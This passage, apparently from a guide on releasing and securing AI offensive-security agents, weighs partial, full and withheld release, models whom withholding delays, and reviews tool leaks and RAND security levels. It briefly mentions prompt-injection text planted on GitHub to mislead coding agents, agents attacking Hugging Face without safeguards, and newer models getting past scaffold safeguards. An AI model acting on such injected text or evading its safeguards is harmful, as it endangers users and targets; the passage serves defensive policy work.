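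Fang and colleagues described their agent and its results but published neither its code nor its prompt. OpenAI had asked them not to make the prompt public, and they offered it to researchers on request. Withholding this material probably kept casual users from copying the agent. It can't have delayed a competent programmer for long, because the agent took 91 lines of code and used a public framework, and the paper listed its tools. Withholding also makes the result harder to check.

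A group that shares material on request has to decide who qualifies. It can ask for an institutional address, a research plan and a promise not to pass on the files, but it can't enforce that promise after it sends them.

Dhakal and colleagues published the code that ran their tests, the configurations, a table of every attempt and a few edited transcripts. They withheld the full logs because publishing them would have spread more attack code than anyone needed to reproduce the study. AISI similarly publishes part of a benchmark and holds back a private set, which keeps those tasks out of models' training data. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks, but they have to trust AISI's scores on the private ones.

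A partial release is the best starting point for most groups. It lets other researchers check the main claim, and the group can add more later but can't take back what it has published.

**Full release.** *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, the paper on ARTEMIS, an agent that tested a large organisation's live network, argues for open tools. It says that human testers cost too much to work continuously and that many organisations can't get access to the closed commercial agents. An open agent lets those organisations test themselves.

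DARPA, the US defence research agency, required finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge to release their systems as open source. The contest, which ended in August 2025, called for software that finds and repairs flaws without human help. In the final, the seven teams' systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Attackers can reuse the part that finds flaws, but the systems also repair flaws for defenders, which an ordinary hacking scaffold doesn't do. That makes them much easier to justify releasing than ARTEX, which was built for breaking in.

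Even live attack material can be worth releasing if attackers already have it. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) studied hidden text on GitHub that tries to mislead AI agents. The researchers removed usernames and credentials but otherwise released the malicious text as they found it, so developers could test their agents against real examples. They warned users never to feed the data to an agent that can act. Every attack was public when the researchers collected it, so the release made the attacks more convenient to obtain but gave attackers no new method.

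### Why ordinary disclosure doesn't fit an agent

The established way for security researchers to publish a flaw is to tell the software's owner privately, allow time for a patch and then publish the details. The delay protects users because an exploit usually has a particular target, and it stops working against anyone who installs the patch.

Coordinated disclosure is hardly possible for a general hacking agent, according to Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*. They compare building an agent to teaching students how to test systems. The prompts describe general methods and the scaffold supplies tools, so there is no single company to warn or patch to wait for.

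An exploit loses value as people install the patch, but a scaffold can become more powerful with newer models, which improved Cochise's success rate by a factor of 16 to 25. Happe and colleagues point out that a tool's author can't control this, and that a new model may get past safeguards that were good enough at release. A three-month delay, which makes an exploit safer to release, therefore helps with a scaffold only if others catch up or defenders prepare in the meantime.

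Ordinary disclosure still applies to each flaw an agent finds, so the software's owner needs the same private report as if a person had found it.

Happe and colleagues say the traditions they draw on disagree about releasing scaffolds, since the hacker tradition of full disclosure favours open release while safety-minded design favours restrictions. They give no single rule, but write that if a tool aids misuse significantly more than defence, the duty to do no harm would require its makers to withhold it. For research that advances both attack and defence, they want the attack components behind controlled access.

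Their advice on models is firmer. They generally favour open-weight models, which defenders can inspect and run themselves, but would keep models with offensive hacking abilities closed and check users' identities. They ask scaffold developers to test their scaffolds with at least two models, which helps separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. They also want developers to publish a safety review that covers what the scaffold will refuse to do, what it can't prevent and how somebody might modify it.

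Such a review also shows attackers which safeguards to remove, but attackers who have the code could find them anyway. Releasing only a compiled program wouldn't hide much either, since language models can help turn it back into readable code.

Export and AI laws may also restrict a release. The European Union's Dual-Use Regulation controls exports of some intrusion software, so a group should get legal advice before sending code to a colleague abroad. The EU's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but Happe and colleagues warn that an open-source release might count as putting a system into service and end the exemption.

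### Whom withholding slows down

Nobody can directly measure whether a tool helps attackers more than defenders. In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) breaks the problem into parts that a group can at least estimate, starting from the point that withholding something delays only those who can't get an equivalent elsewhere.

His model includes sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and defenders. If a developer restricts an AI model, sophisticated attackers and defenders each try to get a substitute by building one, stealing one or waiting for someone else to release one. Each of these two groups has a constant chance per unit of time of getting a substitute, written λ, so its average wait is 1/λ. In the illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers wait 1.05 years on average and defenders wait 1.43 years.

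The chance that a group still has no substitute after time *t* is e^(−λ*t*). Releasing the model immediately therefore increases the group's expected capability at that time by

gain = *q* × e^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to the group. The first row of this table applies the formula to the baseline waits, with the model equally useful to both groups. The other two rows are Commey's own examples. All three look one year ahead.

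| Situation | Attackers' average wait | Defenders' average wait | Attackers' gain | Defenders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers find substitutes slightly faster | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Defenders find them much faster | 5 years | 8 months | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Attackers find them faster, but the model is five times as useful to them | 6 months | 2 years | 0.68 | 0.61 |

In the first row, withholding mainly slows defenders, because attackers are more likely than defenders to have found a substitute by then. In the second row, withholding mainly slows attackers. In the third row, attackers gain slightly more than defenders from a release, even though attackers find substitutes faster.

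Opportunistic attackers may be the best reason to withhold a hacking scaffold. They have few other ways to get a strong model, so a public release gives them nearly its full benefit. A state agency can probably build its own scaffold, but a petty criminal may depend on a free one that is easy to run. The unsophisticated but effective attacks with ARTEX suggest that such attackers matter.

Restrictions can also slow defenders while they are responding to an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attack's commands and code. It finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The agents that had attacked it were running without the usual safeguards, so in this case safeguards hindered the victim more than the attacker. Commey cautions that the case doesn't show that ordinary hosted access caused the attack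 or that a public release would have prevented it.

Commey compares four release policies by weighing the benefits of access against the harm from opportunistic misuse and the disadvantage of being unable to recall a release. He tries 2,048 combinations of values for these factors. Open release with safeguards comes out best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by public release in 31%, controlled access in 18%, and open release with few restrictions in 7%.

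These percentages come from illustrative values, so they are not the odds that each policy is right. Widening or narrowing the ranges of those values moves the share for controlled access between 8% and 32%. The model does show that severe opportunistic misuse favours control, as do sophisticated attackers who would be slow to find a substitute.

### Whether a head start helps defenders

Giving defenders early access seems like a natural compromise, but it creates a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Commey gives the chance of this as

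*P* = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where μ is the rate at which the selected defenders deploy protection, λ is the rate at which sophisticated attackers find a substitute, and τ is the length of the head start. If defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, a one-year head start has only an 11% chance of working. Extending it forever would barely help.

The model is about releasing model weights, but a group can try the same calculation on a scaffold. The scaffold in the earlier example had a lead of 4.7 months. If sophisticated attackers need that long on average to find an equivalent, and defenders need that long on average to make use of the scaffold, a three-month head start for defenders works 36% of the time, and even a much longer one never works more than 50% of the time. If the group helps defenders cut their average to one month, the three-month head start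 works 80% of the time.

Help with deployment can therefore be more useful than a longer delay. A group that holds back its code for three months should use the time to run the scaffold for a few software owners, explain the results and help test their patches. Defenders gain nothing from the delay if the code just sits on a private server.

The model's assumption that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently fits scaffolds badly, because the most likely substitute for a scaffold is someone else's public one, which both sides can download on the same day. How quickly each side uses it then matters more than access. Attackers were using ARTEX within weeks of its release, while many organisations need longer than that to test and install an ordinary patch. This difference supports giving defenders a short head start, provided that they use it.

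### Running ahead of public scaffolds

In *End to end hacking with language models*, Chauvin advises against pushing too far ahead of public scaffolds. This advice could apply to what a group publishes or to what it builds, and the reasons for a limit are different for each.

If a group has only a modest lead over attackers, most of the extra risk from publishing its code falls in the first few months. If attackers need 4.7 months on average to find an equivalent, 81% would still not have found one on their own a month after the release, but only 8% would still be without one after a year. A short delay therefore removes much of the extra risk. With a lead of several years, a few months' delay would make little difference, and the group would need a better reason to release the code at all.

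Building ahead of public tools in private gives attackers nothing unless the scaffold leaks or the agent escapes. It can also help defenders, and Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need to do it. Skilled labour used to be scarce, so criminals either concentrated on valuable targets or used crude automated attacks on everyone else. An agent can make tailored attempts on thousands of small targets, and the campaign can be profitable even if most of them fail. Defenders who wait to see these attacks before studying them will start too late.

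Under the proposal, each version of an attacking agent would go through a standard set of tests, and the results would determine where it could run and who could have it. Its successful attacks inside the audited range would become patch suggestions and tests that software owners could use. The group would then publish the repairs but withhold the agent itself.

Mozilla's experience suggests this can work. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla made 423 security fixes to Firefox in April 2026, compared with a monthly average of 21.5 in 2025. Anthropic's Mythos Preview accounted for 271 of the fixes in a single Firefox release. Anthropic had not released the model publicly at the time, so Firefox users benefited from a capability that most attackers couldn't use.

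But Mozilla has paid staff who can check reports and write patches. The maintainers of cURL, a free networking tool found in billions of devices, struggled more. About 15% of the security reports they received used to be valid, but the share fell to 5% in 2025 as people sent in many AI-written ones. In early 2026 the project stopped paying for reports. Report quality has since improved, and cURL's founder now spends hours a day on good reports, which is better for security but still a lot of work.

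A group has a good case for building ahead if it has somewhere to send its findings. It should agree with software owners beforehand on how many reports they can handle. It should also confirm each flaw before reporting it and include a proposed patch. If a group builds a powerful attacker but has no arrangement for getting flaws fixed, it does little for defenders and creates another tool that could be stolen.

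Zhuo and colleagues accept that restricted models can leak and that others can build their own versions. This supports their view that defenders can't rely on attackers staying behind. But their own proposal carries the same risks, because the agents in the audited ranges could also leak or be rebuilt by others.

### What happened when attack tools leaked

The best-known case is EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows developed by the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, along with other NSA tools. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. In May, criminals used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, ransomware that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain. In June, the NotPetya attack also used EternalBlue and caused billions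 of dollars of damage.

The NSA had one of the world's most capable security organisations and still lost control of its tools. The patch limited the damage but did not protect anyone who was slow to install it. The exploit stayed useful for years, and in 2023 Chauvin's agent used it to take over an old Windows 7 practice machine.

FireEye, a security company that tested its customers' defences, handled a theft better. In December 2020 it announced that state-backed attackers had stolen its testing tools. The same day, it published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules for security software to recognise the tools. It also listed the known flaws that the tools exploited, so that organisations could patch those first. None of the tools exploited an unknown flaw. Investigators later traced the break-in to a much larger Russian espionage campaign that spread through software made by SolarWinds.

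FireEye could respond quickly because it knew exactly which tools it had lost, and none of them relied on flaws unknown to the software's owners. Research groups can prepare in the same way by keeping an inventory of their tools, a draft public warning, and a list of the owners they would have to contact. They can also report each new flaw as soon as they have confirmed it, so that a thief would find few that the owners don't already know about.

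Recognition rules would work less well for an agent because it can write different commands for every target, while FireEye's tools behaved in fairly fixed ways. But some features of a scaffold stay the same, such as its control page, default settings and the way it contacts a model. Censys found ARTEX deployments by their consoles. A group could write rules for these features before anyone steals the scaffold, though a skilled thief would change the features.

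### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, defines five levels of security for the files that contain a trained model. Each level is meant to stop attackers with a certain amount of skill, money and time.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 and several days |
| 2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Up to $10,000 and several weeks |
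| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million and several months |
| 4 | Leading state agencies, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million and a year |
| 5 | The most capable states, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion and several years |

RAND wrote the levels for companies with frontier models, but a small group can ask the same underlying question: who would want its work, and how much would they spend to get it? A group that has only tuned an old open-weight model can probably stop at level 2, which means up-to-date machines, encrypted disks, hardware security keys for logging in and no shared accounts. A group with a scaffold well ahead of public ones, or a collection of working exploits, should aim for level 3. It then also has to consider the risk from its own members, for example by recording every copy and requiring a second person to approve it.

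Almost no university group can reach levels 4 or 5. RAND thought even the large companies could not reach level 5 at the time, and expected them to need help from national security agencies.

When a group uses a frontier model through a provider, the provider holds the weights and has to protect them. The group's weak point is its access, because anyone who steals a key may also get the group's exemption from safeguards. Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use a stolen one. The group can also ask the provider to accept requests only from listed machines and to set a low spending limit, so that unusual use soon stops.

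Theft matters more the further a project is ahead of public tools. Commey's model adds up the rates at which attackers could get a substitute by separate routes, and a group can count theft as one of those routes. Suppose a thief would succeed once in three years on average. If attackers would otherwise wait 4.7 months for an equivalent public tool, the risk of theft shortens the average wait only to 4.2 months. If they would otherwise wait three years, it shortens the wait to 18 months.

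This is a stronger reason for Chauvin's limit than any worry about publication. A group can decide not to publish a scaffold that is years ahead, but keeping it secret then depends on security the group may not be able to afford. A small lead needs less protection because it doesn't last long.

### What a small group can do against a state

Small groups will find it hard to act on Chauvin's warning about states because they can't keep out a determined intelligence agency. They are better off reducing what the agency would gain.

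- **Keep less.** Delete working exploits once the software's owner has what it needs, and delete raw transcripts once the group has checked its results and no investigation needs them. Before a run starts, decide how long to keep each kind of record.
- **Keep it apart.** Store the scaffold, the notes on flaws and the model keys in different places, so that one break-in doesn't yield a complete attack system. Nothing sensitive should be on the laptop that someone takes to a conference.
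- **Limit the people.** Give each member only what their work requires, and remove access on the day they leave.
- **Get help early.** A university's security team or the national cyber security agency may notice an intrusion that three researchers would miss. The group should know whom to call before it has anything valuable.

*Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* (Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish, 2024) suggests that AI laboratories borrow security practices from fields such as nuclear energy and construction. A SCIF is a secure room for handling classified information. A small group can't build one, but it can do its most sensitive work on a computer that never connects to a network, and keep that computer in a locked office.

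Deleting transcripts makes results harder to check and old incidents harder to find. The group can keep the small files that record each run's settings and move the transcripts it still needs to encrypted disks kept offline. It shouldn't delete anything while still searching old runs for harm to outsiders.

A state may also use open pressure rather than theft. Happe and colleagues note that in April 2026 the US government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos. A government might ask a small group for early access, offer funding with conditions or tell it not to publish. The group will be better prepared if it has already written down who may receive its tools and who decides. It should send such requests to its institution's lawyers so that no researcher has to answer an official alone.

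Some projects may still produce something that the group can't protect. If a state would plausibly spend millions of dollars to steal the finished tool, and its theft would do serious harm, a small group with little more than a locked office shouldn't build it. They can study part of the problem, test a weaker version or take the idea to an organisation with better security. The group has to decide before the work starts, because a thief may copy the tool before the group decides to delete it.
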